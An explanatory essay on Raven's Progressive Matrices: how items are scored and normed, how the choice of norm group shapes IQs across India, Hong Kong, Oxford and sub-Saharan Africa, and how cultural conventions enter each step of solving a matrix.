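# Culture and intelligence tests: Raven's matrices and the comparison of human and machine scores

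## What Raven's matrices are and how a score is made

Raven's Progressive Matrices is a nonverbal test of reasoning that the English psychologist John C. Raven introduced in 1936. Each item shows a pattern with a missing piece, which the test taker chooses from six or eight options. Schools, clinics, armies and research laboratories use the test. Many psychologists long described it as fair to people of any culture, largely because it requires no reading, writing or speaking. Scores nevertheless differ between countries, social classes and generations, and psychologists disagree about what the differences mean. Much of that disagreement depends on how answers are converted into a score.

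### A matrix item

In the harder versions of the test an item is a grid of three rows and three columns with the bottom right cell empty. The instructions tell people to look along the rows and down the columns, find the rules, and use the rules to work out what belongs in the gap. Here is an invented example, with the figures put into words:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | ring, one dot | cross, two dots | star, three dots |
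| Middle row | cross, one dot | star, two dots | ring, three dots |
| Bottom row | star, one dot | ring, two dots | ? |

In an example puzzle, every row has one ring, one cross and one star. The bottom row already has a star and a ring, so the missing figure is a cross. The number of dots also rises by one with each step to the right, so the cross needs three dots. Someone who found only the shape rule might choose a cross with two dots, and someone who noticed only the dots might choose a star with three. Real items include such half-right answers among the options.

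Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, sorted the rules in the Advanced version into five types. The example uses two of them, a set of three values spread across a row (the shapes) and a steady increase (the dots). In other items, a feature stays constant along a row but changes between rows, two figures add up to a third, or a feature appears in only two of a row's three cells. Much of an item's difficulty comes from the number of rules. When 12 university students attempted 32 classified items, the number of rules, excluding the constant ones, accounted for 57 percent of the variation in error rates.

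### Where the test came from

John C. Raven was a student of Charles Spearman, the psychologist who gave *g* its name. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones, and *g* is the general factor that summarises those positive correlations. Spearman avoided calling it "intelligence" and, as Carpenter and colleagues note, never defined precisely what it consisted of. Anastasi, in *Some Emerging Trends in Psychological Measurement*, a review of fifty years of testing, warned against mistaking such a summary for a single thing in the head that produces the correlations. She wrote that psychologists had increasingly come to treat such factors as descriptions of consistent behaviour, and no longer as fixed underlying causes.

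Spearman divided *g* into two components, which Raven's son, also a psychologist named John Raven, describes in Raven (2000), *The Raven's Progressive Matrices*. Eductive ability is the capacity to make sense of something confusing by working out how its parts relate. Reproductive ability is the capacity to absorb and recall what other people have already made explicit. The elder Raven built the matrices to measure eductive ability and the Mill Hill vocabulary scale to measure reproductive ability. Among people of the same age, the two scores correlate at about .5, so they overlap considerably but aren't interchangeable. He used abstract figures because he thought that verbal tests, and tests in which people handle objects, drew on processes besides eduction, while meaningless shapes came closest to isolating it (Raven, 1940, *Matrix Tests*).

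The test Raven first published is now called the Standard version. It has 60 items in five sets of twelve, and each set opens with almost self-evident problems that teach people how to approach the later ones. Vogelzang, Wigdorowitz and Tsimpli (2026), in *Challenging existing Raven's norms based on children attending government schools in India*, describe it as suitable for the general population from the age of six. It distinguishes poorly between people at the extremes of ability, who find nearly every item too hard or too easy, so two other versions cover those ranges. The Coloured version, with 36 items, is for children between 4 and 11, and psychologists also use it with elderly people and people with learning difficulties. The Advanced version is for people of above-average ability from the age of 12, and its 36 main items follow a set of 12 that often serves as practice. A recent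 revision, Raven's 2, combines all three versions.

### From a raw score to an IQ

The raw score is the number of items answered correctly. Whether it is excellent or poor depends on how other people did, so a psychologist compares it with the scores of a norm group, a sample of people whose results define what counts as average. Norms for children are set by age. In the British norms of 1979, based on a sample of 3,250 schoolchildren, a raw score of 38 out of 60 on the Standard version put a ten-year-old exactly in the middle of the age group, but it put a child of twelve and a half at the 25th percentile, level with or above only about a quarter of children that age.

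An IQ restates such a position on a scale where the norm group's mean is 100 and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean, is 15. In its simplest form the conversion is:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − norm group's mean) ÷ norm group's standard deviation

Suppose a norm group averages 40 items correct with a standard deviation of 8. A person who gets 56 correct is 16 items, or two standard deviations, above the mean, so their IQ is 100 + 15 × 2 = 130. If scores are normally distributed, about 97.7 percent of the norm group score lower, which puts an IQ of 130 at roughly the 98th percentile.

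Raw scores often do not follow a normal curve. The younger Raven found that scores within an age group were frequently lopsided and sometimes had two peaks. He called converting them to IQs generally unjustifiable and preferred plain percentiles. His father had not used IQs either. In 1940 he placed each person in one of five classes, from those who outscored 95 percent of their age group down to those whom 95 percent outscored. Test makers who want IQs usually estimate what share of the norm group falls below each raw score, then assign the IQ that has the same share below it on a normal curve. This conversion therefore partly produces the bell shape of published IQs.

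An IQ is therefore a rank within a group, not an amount of anything. The scale has no zero, so a person at 130 does not have 30 percent more of something than a person at 100. Its steps also do not correspond to a fixed number of right answers. In Vogelzang and colleagues' norms for Indian pupils on the Coloured version, an eight-year-old scores 80 for exactly 10 correct items and 100 for anything from 16 to 18.

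The rank is also relative to a particular group. Anastasi described norms as a record of how a specified population performed at a given time and place. In the Dortmund Vital Study, which *The latent organization of white matter microstructure* draws on, adults taking Raven's 2 answered 64 percent of the items correctly on average, and their mean IQ was 112. The IQ figure cannot be calculated from the 64 percent alone. The published norms stop at age 69, so the IQs of the nine older participants may be too low.

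### What the rank is supposed to show

Psychologists read the score as a sign of a latent trait, an ability they cannot observe directly and so infer from answers to test items. For Raven's matrices, that trait is usually fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems without relying on specific learned knowledge. Its counterpart, crystallized intelligence, is the knowledge and skills a person has already built up. The psychologist Raymond Cattell published the two terms in 1943, although Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, uses the two men's letters to show that Cattell had taken the distinction from the neuropsychologist Donald Hebb and renamed it.

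Whether a score deserves that reading depends partly on its reliability, or consistency. A test is reliable if people who take it twice end up in much the same order, which gives a correlation near 1 between their two sets of scores. When 629 Indian pupils retook the Coloured version after about a year, Vogelzang and colleagues found a correlation of .52, well below the .71 from an earlier study over the same interval. With a correlation of .52, a pupil's rank can change considerably between tests, though some of the movement may reflect real changes in the children over the year.

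A test is valid if its scores measure what people take them to measure, and so support the conclusions people draw from them. A reliable test may not be valid, just as kitchen scales that always read 200 grams too heavy are consistent but wrong. No one can measure fluid intelligence directly, so the evidence that the matrices measure it is indirect, and most of it consists of correlations with other tasks. One analysis mapped tests given to 241 high school students, placing tests with similar results close together. Raven's matrices were near the centre with other complex reasoning tests, while simpler tests of words, numbers or spatial forms clustered towards the edges. Carpenter and colleagues also ran an experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They first taught 45 students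 a strategy for the puzzle, so that solving it was mostly a matter of keeping track of goals and subgoals. Errors on the puzzle correlated at .77 with errors on the matrices, which is hard to explain if the matrices measure only skill with shapes.

The evidence has two limits. The 2015 article *Raven's is not a pure measure of general intelligence* points out that a pure measure of *g* would have to share nothing but *g* with narrower groups of tests and measure almost nothing unique to itself, and it describes the existing findings as very mixed. The second limit is who took the tests. Gonthier (2022), in *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing*, ranks matrices among the best measures of fluid intelligence, "at least in educated samples". High school and college students have all spent years with printed diagrams, multiple-choice questions and geometric shapes, so differences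 in that experience can explain little of the difference in their scores, and reasoning is a more plausible explanation for the rest. That inference is much weaker for people with little schooling.

### From "culture-free" to "culture-reduced"

The idea that a test could escape culture grew out of dissatisfaction with earlier tests. Alfred Binet's scale, published in France in 1905, was meant to find children who would struggle at school, and Binet took its problems from schoolwork. The elder Raven objected that testers could never be sure everyone had had an equal chance to pick up the necessary information, since language, schooling and everyday life vary from place to place. He wrote that his own test was "independent of language and training". He reported satisfactory results from deaf children and from Spanish refugee children, but gave no figures for either group.

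Cattell pursued the same goal under the name "culture-free". His test had seven nonverbal parts, which examiners explained through worked examples instead of spoken instructions. As Brown recounts, Cattell and his colleagues wrote a test performance as a sum of terms that included inherited ability, how close a person's upbringing was to the cultural medium of the test, and how familiar the person was with being tested. In a culture-free test, the last two terms would not vary between people. When they compared American-born and immigrant children on four tests, Cattell's came second, behind an existing performance test. *Resting-state fMRI functional connectivity of the left temporal parietal junction* describes four kinds of task in a current edition of his test: continuing a series, finding the odd ones out, completing matrices, and choosing the drawing that reproduces a given arrangement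 of figures.

Both tests were designed to remove one or more sources of cultural difference, such as language, literacy and the value people place on speed. They used no words beyond the instructions and showed only simple shapes, which seemed to leave little room for culture to affect scores. But a test without words may still depend on culture, because people may have to learn to read a diagram or to expect a row of figures to follow a rule.

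By the 1980s Anastasi was calling the effort to make culture-free tests a false start. She argued that no test can be free of culture because human behaviour is not. The tests also predicted success at school and work less well than ordinary intelligence tests did, and culturally diverse groups often scored no better on them. The essay *The Illusion of Culture-free Intelligence Testing* calls culture-free intelligence itself a contradiction in terms. Test scores rose steeply in many countries during the twentieth century, and Fox and Mitchum (2013) note in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on "Culture-Free" Tests* that the largest gains came on Raven's matrices and similar tests, which were supposed to be unaffected by changes in culture.

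Cattell renamed his test "Culture Fair". According to *Testy inteligencji „culture-fair”* (1997), a Polish article on such tests, he defined the term in 1971 as a test that uses material and habits common to all cultures and tries to minimise the influence of culturally specific skills. He added that a culture-fair test need not erase differences between races or classes if they really exist, and he used "culture-reduced" to mean the same thing. "Culture-reduced" is the easiest of these names to defend, because it means only that culture matters less than it does on, for example, a vocabulary test, which researchers can check. *A Psychometric Analysis of Raven's Colored Progressive Matrices*, a paper on guessing and carelessness, still uses the older name, calling the Coloured version a "culture-free measure".

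Researchers now also give matrix items to AI systems. A norm table can convert a machine's number of correct answers to an IQ, just as it does a person's. But the table ranks the machine among people of a certain age, in a certain country and year, and all the evidence connecting that rank to fluid intelligence comes from studies of people. It is therefore unclear what an IQ of 130 measures in a machine.

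## Whose average counts as 100

In two projects between 2016 and 2022, research assistants gave the Coloured version of Raven's matrices to 1,752 pupils, aged 8 to 11, at free government schools in Delhi, Hyderabad and Patna. When Vogelzang and colleagues looked up the pupils' scores in the published Indian norms, 1,375 of them (78.5 percent) had an IQ of 80 or lower, which, taken literally, marked them as possibly having intellectual difficulties. In a group that resembles the norm group, about 9 percent would be expected to score that low.

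The norm group consisted of 338 children, all at private schools. About 94 percent of their parents had at least a diploma or a degree. The publisher, Pearson, tested only children who could read, write and speak English. Roughly two-thirds of India's schoolchildren go to government schools. Of the 1,752 pupils tested in government schools, three gave English as their first language. Vogelzang and colleagues knew the parents' occupations for about half of the pupils, and in the great majority of those families at least one parent did work such as driving, building, selling goods or cleaning houses. An IQ from the published norms therefore ranked these pupils against children from much better educated and probably much richer families.

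The norm group was also small, with 338 children aged 4 to 11, or an average of about 42 for each year of age. Yet the table puts an 11-year-old with 16 correct answers at percentile 0.1, roughly the lowest child in a thousand. A group of 338 is too small to observe such a rank, so it presumably comes from extending a curve past the data. Raven warned about a milder case, in which the 95th percentile in a group of 50 depends entirely on the second and third highest scorers.

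### What new norms repair

Vogelzang and colleagues made a new table from their own sample. On the old table, an 11-year-old who gets 16 of the 36 items right and one who gets only 10 right both have an IQ below 60, so the table doesn't distinguish between them. On the new table, the first child has an IQ of 95, at the 37th percentile, and the second has an IQ of 80, at the 9th percentile.

This helps a teacher pick out the pupils who most need support, which is hard to do with a table that puts most of the class at the bottom.

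The new norms put the average government-school pupil at about 100, as any norms do for the group they are based on. They don't change the number of correct answers, which averaged 17.2 for the 8-year-olds and 19.3 for the 11-year-olds.

For the same reason, the new norms cannot explain why government-school pupils score lower than private-school pupils. The two samples differ in parents' education, family background, language of schooling and range of cities. Vogelzang and colleagues attribute the low scores to a poor fit between the test and the children's experience, and reject the idea of an innate difficulty with visual reasoning. Other evidence may support this explanation, but the new table does not, because it would be equally orderly whatever had lowered the scores. Vogelzang and colleagues had only total scores, so they could not check whether particular items were unusually hard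 for these children.

The boys in the sample averaged 18.9 correct answers and the girls 17.3. Vogelzang and colleagues suggest that girls from poorer families may find it harder to attend school regularly, though they had no direct evidence of this. Separate norms for girls and boys would set both averages at 100, which would remove the gap from the IQs without changing whatever caused it.

The new table would rank most private-school pupils too high, so a psychologist who relied on it could miss a child there who needs help. The sample included only pupils in years 4 and 5, so it left out 11-year-olds already in year 6, who may well score higher. Neither table shows how a child compares with Indian children in general. That comparison would need a sample from every region and social class, which Vogelzang and colleagues say does not yet exist.

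### Hong Kong and Oxford

The choice of norm group matters just as much when a Western sample has the lower scores. Mark and Dowker (2015), in *Linguistic influence on mathematical development is specific rather than pervasive*, gave the Coloured version to primary school pupils in Hong Kong and Oxford, mostly between 6 and 9 years old. In Hong Kong, pupils who learned mathematics in Chinese averaged 31.1 out of 36, and those who learned it in English averaged 30.0. The Oxford pupils averaged 25.3.

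The scores of the younger children show what happens when the norm group changes. The 22 pupils in the Chinese-medium group averaged 29.95 correct, with a standard deviation of 3.00. The 24 Oxford pupils averaged 24.17, with a standard deviation of 3.84. Suppose the Oxford pupils were the norm group. The average pupil in the Chinese-medium group would then have an IQ of

100 + 15 × (29.95 − 24.17) ÷ 3.84 ≈ 123

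With the Hong Kong pupils as the norm group, the average Oxford pupil would have an IQ of

100 + 15 × (24.17 − 29.95) ÷ 3.00 ≈ 71

The same gap of almost six items equals 23 IQ points when the Oxford group is the norm and 29 when the other group is, because the Oxford scores were more spread out. A gap in IQ points therefore depends on the spread of the norm group's scores as well as their average.

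These groups, of 47, 43 and 49 pupils from four schools in mostly middle-class areas, are far too small to serve as norms. Mark and Dowker were studying how number words affect arithmetic, and they used the matrices to check whether the groups were comparable. They left out children whose scores lay two standard deviations from their group's mean, which narrows the spread and so enlarges the gap in IQ points. Still, larger samples show a gap in the same direction. Raven reports that norms from Hong Kong were above most others, and that norms from Taiwan exceeded those of other countries by the most.

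### Differences between countries

Most comparisons between countries use whatever norms local researchers happened to collect. Raven gathered many of these and found that industrialised societies tested at about the same time had similar results. British norms from 1979 were close to those from Germany, Australia and New Zealand, and norms for Chinese cities later matched them. Norms were lower in Brazil, Turkey, Malaysia, Puerto Rico and a remote mountain area of Peru, and somewhat low in rural Ireland and parts of Newfoundland.

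But Raven added that most of the low norms, with Peru's a notable exception, were higher than Britain's in 1938, so an average child from most of these places would have scored above the British average that year. British scores had risen that much in about forty years. Raven inferred that whatever raised scores over time could also have produced the differences between countries. The comparison makes that explanation possible but does not establish it, since two gaps of similar size can have different causes.

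The largest comparison of this kind is a meta-analysis, *Variation in Raven's Progressive Matrices scores across time and place*. Brouwers, Van de Vijver and Van Hemert (2009) combined results from 798 samples, covering 244,316 people in 45 countries, from studies published between 1944 and 2003. They found three independent predictors of performance. The first was a sample's educational age, roughly how far its members had got in school. The second was the year of publication, with later samples scoring higher. The third was a national measure they call educational permeation, which combines what a country puts into education with what it gets out.

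Educational permeation predicted scores even after Brouwers and colleagues controlled for the sample's own educational age. So two groups with similar schooling could be expected to score differently if one lived in a country with a stronger education system. School quality may be part of the reason, but educational permeation is also closely tied to economic development, and richer countries differ from poorer ones in health, diet and much else. A correlation across 45 countries cannot separate these influences.

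Because scores rise with publication year, anyone who compares a sample tested in 1995 with norms from 1960 has to allow for the rise in between. Vogelzang and colleagues cite an average of three IQ points a decade. But Brouwers and colleagues found that the rise seemed smaller in developed countries than in emerging ones, so a single rate of correction will be wrong for some countries.

### Social class within countries

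A national average also depends on who was in the sample, because scores differ between social classes. The researchers who tested British children for the 1979 norms recorded the father's social class. Among children of the same age, class correlated at .30 with scores on the Standard version and accounted for about 9 percent of the variation, so most of the variation lay within classes. Region accounted for 2.6 percent of all the variation in scores, and for only 0.5 percent once Raven had allowed for class. Class was more strongly related to vocabulary than to matrices scores, accounting for 16 percent of the variation on the Mill Hill vocabulary scale that age left unexplained.

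The gap can be much wider where rich and poor children go to different schools. Anum (2022), in *Does Socio-Economic Status Have Different Impact on Fluid and Crystallized Abilities?*, compared children between 6 and 12 in Accra, Ghana. On the Coloured version, 125 children from two public schools averaged 16.4 correct, and 60 from one private school averaged 25.3. The gap was about four items among the youngest (11.9 against 16.3) and twelve among those aged 10 to 11 (17.9 against 29.9). This does not prove that the gap widens as children grow up, because the study tested different children at each age, and only 12 of those aged 10 to 11 attended the private school. Anum had earlier found that better-off Ghanaian children scored close to British norms.

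When scores differ this much between schools, the average of a combined sample depends heavily on the share of children from each. Anum's figures would give an average of about 17 correct if one child in ten came from the private school and about 21 if half did, and neither average would describe a typical pupil at either kind of school.

Class and ethnicity often overlap, so it is hard to say how much of a gap in scores to attribute to each. Raven gives figures for an anonymous American school district he calls "Westown". In 1986 the median score for 14-year-olds on the Standard version was 44 among white pupils, 43 among Asian, 40 among Hispanic and 38 among black pupils, with about 50 pupils in each group. In the full sample of adolescents, class and ethnicity together accounted for 15 percent of the variation in scores, beyond what age explained. Ethnicity explained 7 of those percentage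 points after Raven allowed for class, class explained 4 after he allowed for ethnicity, and the remaining 4 could be attributed to either.

Dolean and Cãlugãr (2020), in *How Reliably Can We Measure a Child’s True IQ?*, examined the same overlap in Romania, where schools have used low test scores to justify placing Roma children in separate classes or schools. They tested 500 first-grade children from the same communities, 322 of them Roma. The Roma children averaged 14.9 correct on the Coloured version and the others 20.4. Ethnicity accounted for 18 percent of the variation in scores when Dolean and Cãlugãr allowed for age, but only 3 percent when they also allowed for the parents' education, the family's income and the number of people per room.

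According to the paper's subtitle, socio-economic status can explain "most" of the ethnic difference, but measured in items the share is closer to half. The analysis linked 3.0 items of the 5.8-item gap to the three family measures and left 2.8 unexplained. Parents' education had the strongest link. Educated parents differ from others in many ways, so the analysis cannot show how far the gap would shrink if Roma parents had spent longer at school. It also cannot show what explains the other 2.8 items, because three measures give only a rough summary of a family's circumstances.

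### The dispute over African averages

The argument over average IQs in sub-Saharan Africa is largely about which samples to count. In *IQ and the Wealth of Nations* (2002) and a second book in 2006, the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen assigned average IQs to many countries. They set the British average at 100 and adjusted for the age of the norms. Their average for sub-Saharan Africa was below 70.

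Some of the national figures came from very unusual samples. Gonthier writes that Lynn and Vanhanen's figure for Equatorial Guinea came from a school in Spain for disabled and brain-damaged children. After Berhanu reviewed their first book, Vanhanen wrote to him that Lynn had found a new study of Ethiopia, which would give the country an IQ of 71. Its sample was 134 children in one orphanage.

Jelte Wicherts, a psychologist then at the University of Amsterdam, and two colleagues tried to settle the matter by stating in advance which studies they would accept. *A systematic literature review of the average IQ of sub-Saharan Africans* (2010) covered tests other than Raven's and gave an average of about 82 on British norms. A companion review, *Raven's test performance of sub-Saharan Africans* (2010), gave an average of about 80 on American norms.

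Lynn and Gerhard Meisenberg replied that many of the samples in the first review were unrepresentative, some because they came from elite schools. They kept 26 of its 44 samples, added two more and obtained an average of 69. The two sides agreed almost perfectly on the average IQ of all but two of the samples, so the choice of samples explains nearly all of the disagreement.

Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas (2010), in *The dangers of unsystematic selection methods and the representativeness of 46 samples*, answered that Lynn and Meisenberg had applied their reasons for excluding samples mainly to those with high averages. These are some of their examples:

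| Reason for leaving a sample out | Sample left out (average IQ) | Samples kept despite a similar problem (average IQ) |
|---|---|---|
| The people were well educated | English-speaking South Africans (84) | African immigrants in Belgium who had finished high school (70) |
| The children attended a fee-paying school | Nigerian pupils (96) | Two samples from fee-paying schools (59 and 72) |
| The children's ages were unknown | One sample (91) | Five samples (63 to 72) |
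| The test was a poor guide to overall IQ | A sample that repeated strings of digits (94) | A sample that arranged coloured blocks (68) |

They then looked for a pattern across all the samples. Two doctoral students, who did not know the average IQs, rated 46 samples on five criteria, including whether the researchers had drawn the sample at random and its members had a normal social and economic background for their country. Wicherts also rated the samples, and they used the most common of the three ratings. Together, the five criteria accounted for under 7 percent of the variation in which samples Lynn and Meisenberg kept, while a sample's average IQ alone accounted for 56 percent. Lynn and Meisenberg had kept every sample with an average below 70 and rejected every one above 85.

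That pattern alone does not prove that they chose samples for their low scores. If pupils at elite schools score higher, as they did in Accra, correctly removing elite samples would also remove many high averages. The ratings only partly resolve this objection. The raters agreed least about social background, which matters most here. Samples with a normal background averaged about 4 points less than the others, but the margin of error was so wide that the true difference could be zero or more than 10 points.

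Two other results are stronger evidence against the figure of 69. When Wicherts and colleagues kept only the nine samples that met at least four of their five standards, the average was still about 79 or 80. When they combined all the results they could find, including those from Raven's tests, the average across 109 samples and 37,811 people was 76.5. They calculated that lowering this average to 69 would require discarding every sample above 74.5, and so two-thirds of the people.

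The same argument continued over the Raven's results, with Lynn objecting to the samples of school pupils in the companion review and arriving at an average of 67 on British norms. In *Another failure to replicate Lynn’s estimate of the average IQ* (2010), Wicherts and his co-authors used only samples that researchers had drawn by stratified or clustered random methods and described as representative, and again could not reproduce the low figure.

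The published data therefore support an average in the high seventies or around 80 much better than one below 70. But the 109 samples behind this average are not a random sample of the region's population. They range from rural children to pupils at selective schools, and a different mix could move the average by several points.

Both sides accept that there is a gap. An IQ of 80 is at about the 9th percentile of the British norm group, and 69 is at about the 2nd. Gonthier, who rejects the idea that matrices are fair to all cultures, still calls the lower scores of most non-Western groups "a robust result and not a matter of debate". The two sides disagree about how large the gap is in Africa, what causes it, and whether a score on the matrices means the same thing there as in Britain. Wicherts and his co-authors concluded that nobody knows how far Africans' scores on Raven's tests reflect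 general intelligence.

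## How culture enters the solving of a matrix

A low score can come from weak reasoning or from unfamiliar material, and telling them apart requires knowing how people solve an item. A test's cultural loading is the degree to which doing well on it draws on knowledge, habits or conventions that vary between cultures. A vocabulary test has a high loading. In a wordless test, any loading must enter somewhere between looking at the grid and choosing an option. Carpenter and colleagues inferred the steps in that process from the behaviour of American students, and Gonthier examined what a person must already have learned to complete each step.

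### How students solve an item

Twelve students at Carnegie Mellon University solved 34 items on a screen, talking aloud while a camera recorded where they looked. All of them worked piece by piece. They usually began with the top row, looked back and forth between neighbouring cells, scanned the whole row several times and then moved down. They also found the rules one at a time. Among items that differed mainly in their number of rules, students took about 10 seconds to state each rule when there were two and about 24 seconds when there were three. Row scans rose from about 7 with one rule to 25 with three.

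Carpenter and colleagues then wrote two computer programs that solve items in this way. The first, FAIRAVEN, compares neighbouring cells, looks for a rule that fits the differences, checks it on the second row and applies it to the third. It solved 23 of the 34 items, the same as the median student. The second, BETTERAVEN, can also keep track of its goals, go back when a guess fails, and handle figures that have no counterpart in the next cell. It solved 32 items, about as many as the best student, but fewer when the researchers reduced the number of goals it could store. They concluded that students differ mainly in how many goals they can manage at once and how well they find abstract relations.

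Both programs work from hand-coded descriptions instead of pictures. A separate group of people described each cell in words, and the researchers coded the most common descriptions, such as "a square", "a line" and "striped". They defended this shortcut on the grounds that their students had no trouble seeing the figures and that scores on the matrices correlate with scores on non-visual tests. The defence is reasonable for university students, but the shortcut means that people have already recognised the shapes, divided each cell into parts and named them before the programs start. People from another culture might do any of those things differently.

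### Reading the grid in order

Gonthier divides the process into seven steps. The earlier item with rings, crosses and stars can illustrate all of them if the dots also change position:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | ring, one dot to its left | cross, two dots to its left | star, three dots to its left |
| Middle row | cross, one dot above it | star, two dots above it | ring, three dots above it |
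| Bottom row | star, one dot to its right | ring, two dots to its right | ? |

The answer is a cross with three dots to its right. The shapes and the number of dots follow the same rules as before, and the position of the dots stays the same along a row.

The solver first looks over the grid, which works best if they read it row by row, in order. People who read English tend to scan pictures from left to right, while readers of Arabic and Hebrew tend to scan them from right to left. Someone who scans the top row from the right sees three dots, then two, then one, which is just as regular as the same row read from the left. But in the bottom row they reach the gap first, and in items where two figures add up to a third, they see the sum before its parts.

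Gonthier cites reports that people who normally read from right to left struggled with matrices in the usual layout or failed at them completely. The evidence is thin, since it comes from an unpublished 1975 dissertation that Gonthier cites through later accounts. Still, some testers in Arabic-speaking countries now use mirror images of the items.

People also have to learn that a set of pictures can form a series. A study of health-education pictures in rural African hospitals found that viewers unfamiliar with picture series often did not realise that successive pictures showed the same thing at different moments. People learn this convention from comic books and, less directly, from printed tables and spreadsheets. Among Zinacantec Maya weavers in Mexico, the use of grid patterns is related to schooling.

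### Taking a cell apart and naming its parts

Next the solver has to separate a star with a dot beside it into a star and a dot. Someone who sees a single figure, like an emblem, can compare it with other whole figures but cannot find separate rules for the shapes and the dots. Several researchers working in Africa, Ecuador and Indonesia reported that people reproduced a design's overall form and paid little attention to its parts, though other studies did not find this. The psychologist John Berry linked such habits to how people live. He concluded that the Temne of Sierra Leone, who farm, attend more to the whole and less to the parts than Inuit hunters do.

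Gonthier warns against calling this an inability. People may be able to separate the parts but see no reason why the parts should matter. If so, a clearer explanation of the task might help them a great deal, but it would not if they could not see the parts.

In the third step the solver describes each part by its shape, number and position, and keeps the descriptions in mind. Names for the shapes make this easier. Carpenter and colleagues printed the full session of an average-scoring student, who began by saying "there's diamond, square, triangle". When researchers studied Himba speakers in Namibia, their language had no words for circles, squares or triangles, and they found regular shapes no easier to learn than irregular ones. Among the Kpelle of Liberia, the nearest word to "circle" also covered pots, frogs and turtles.

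Position raises a similar problem. English speakers say the dots in the top row are to the left of the shapes. Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, has no words for left and right in this sense, and its speakers use compass directions. Facing north, they would say the dots are west of the ring. If they turned to face east with the booklet still in front of them, they would say the dots are north of the ring, while an English speaker would still say they are to its left. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, also remember arrangements of objects by compass direction.

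These habits help speakers of both languages point quickly and accurately to places hundreds of kilometres away, even from a closed room. Gonthier expects the same habits to make a matrix harder to hold in memory, but this is a deduction from studies of how people remember scenes and objects, not matrix items.

There is some direct evidence that people outside American universities use words to solve matrices. In the 1960s the psychologist S. H. Irvine filmed children in Central Africa as they worked on Raven's test and found that many were talking to themselves under their breath. Some told him they were using English and some their own language, but most mixed the two. Irvine concluded that differences in language explained part of the variation in scores, though the film cannot show how much the choice of words helped or hurt the children.

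### Matching and comparing cells

The solver must now decide which figure in one cell corresponds to which figure in the next. FAIRAVEN first pairs figures that have the same name and then pairs the rest, as students seemed to do. In the top row this pairs dots with dots, leaving the ring, the cross and the star as three values of one feature. A person whose language has one word for everything round might pair the ring with the dots instead, and then neither rule would work. Colours can cause the same confusion in tests that use them, because some languages have one word for both blue and green.

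This fourth step is hard even for people who share the test designer's vocabulary. In some items of the Advanced version, the figures' names are misleading. The solver has to group a rectangle with a line because both are horizontal, and ignore the other rectangles. In 74 percent of the cases where students got such items wrong, their comments showed that they had matched the wrong figures or could not decide which ones to match.

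After matching the figures, the solver judges what has changed between them. Test takers learn to ignore some differences, such as a flaw in the printing, and to count others, such as the difference between left and right. Speakers of some Mayan languages and members of some Tamil communities treated mirror images as identical even after researchers had told them not to. To someone with that habit, a star with a dot on its left is the same as a star with a dot on its right. The top and bottom rows of the example would then follow the same rule for position, and a cross with three dots to its left would look like a correct answer.

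Learning to read may teach people to notice such differences, since a child who reads English has to tell "b" from "d". If so, people in any country who cannot read would be at the same disadvantage.

### Finding the rule and choosing an answer

In the sixth step, the solver turns the comparisons into rules by guessing a rule from the first row, checking it against the second and applying it to the third. For the dots, this requires attention to exact number. Speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language with few or no number words, do very poorly at matching quantities. Such languages are rare, but people probably differ more often in how much they care about exact quantities. Researchers who worked in Zambia in the 1960s thought it almost impossible for a child below school age to notice adults treating exact quantities as at all important.

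Some rules involve movement. If the arrows in a row point to twelve, four and eight o'clock, a solver can describe them as one arrow turning clockwise or as a list of three directions. In 21 items where Carpenter and colleagues heard both kinds of description, students made errors 31 percent of the time when they described a change and 53 percent when they gave only a list. A person who is not used to seeing pictures as stages of a movement might miss the more successful description. But a list is often enough to find the answer. Better students also favoured descriptions of change, so general ability may explain much of the difference in error rates.

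Finally, the solver works out the missing figure and looks for it among the options. Some people skip much of the earlier work by eliminating options or picking the one that stands out most. Which option stands out may depend on experience. In a 1970s study, Aboriginal Australians tended to choose an option that repeated the cell above the gap, which in the example would be a ring with three dots above it. French pupils may recognise the royal fleur-de-lys in one item of the Coloured version, although Gonthier knows of no data on whether such symbols affect scores.

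Choosing from a set of options is a learned practice. Greenfield (1997), in *You Can't Take It with You*, describes an attempt to test how Zinacantec Maya people, who had little or no schooling, continued striped patterns. In one version, the researchers laid coloured sticks in a wooden frame and participants added more to continue the pattern, which they did very well. In the other, participants saw a striped pattern on paper and had to choose the matching one from three others. Children put their choice on top of the original, turned it round, or piled up all four papers.

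Greenfield thinks the participants were trying to build something with the papers, because it made no sense to them that anyone would hand them material only for it to be rejected. The result shows clearly that failure on paper did not mean an inability to continue patterns. It is weaker evidence about multiple choice in particular, because the paper version used drawings instead of sticks and also asked participants to choose instead of build. Either change could have caused the confusion.

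### The matrix as a cultural genre

Greenfield later called the matrix "a conventionalized cultural genre", a phrase that Gonthier adopts. The comparison is with forms such as the crossword, which a clever person can fail simply because they don't know how crosswords work. In the 1997 article she argues that an ability test works only if the tester and the test taker share certain values, ideas about knowledge and ways of communicating.

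Her example of values comes from Liberia, where researchers asked Kpelle participants to sort 20 objects. The researchers expected groups such as foods and tools, but participants paired a knife with a potato, because the knife cuts the potato, and often explained that a wise man would do it that way. When the exasperated researchers asked how a fool would do it, the participants made four categories of five objects each. They were able to sort by category but did not consider it the intelligent answer.

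The way a tester words a question can hide an ability too. In Senegal, Greenfield poured water from a wide beaker into a narrow one and asked Wolof children whether the amount had changed. Unschooled children were silent when she asked why they said it was the same, but when she asked why it was the same, they gave reasons as good as those of children in Geneva. Schoolchildren could answer both questions. She suggests that writing had taught them to separate a statement about the world from the world itself.

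Schooling is therefore central to her argument. She expects people with equally high levels of formal education to share most of the conventions of testing, wherever they live, so a test made for one such group could be used with another. But she holds that a multiple-choice test can never be fair to everyone. She also cites findings from Africa and Madagascar that scores on Raven's matrices rose with years of schooling and fell with time since leaving school. These findings fit her account, but they could also mean that school improves reasoning itself, or that more able children stay in school longer. Experiments that change people's schooling or practice can better separate these explanations.

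If her account is right and the matrices favour people with long practice in print, diagrams and school exercises, it is much less surprising that the children in Hong Kong outscored those in Oxford. That result would be odd if the matrices simply favoured Western people.

### What people did with blocks

A tester learns little from a matrix about how someone went wrong, because the test taker only points to an option. Testers learn more from block design tests, where they can watch every move as the test taker copies a printed pattern with coloured cubes.

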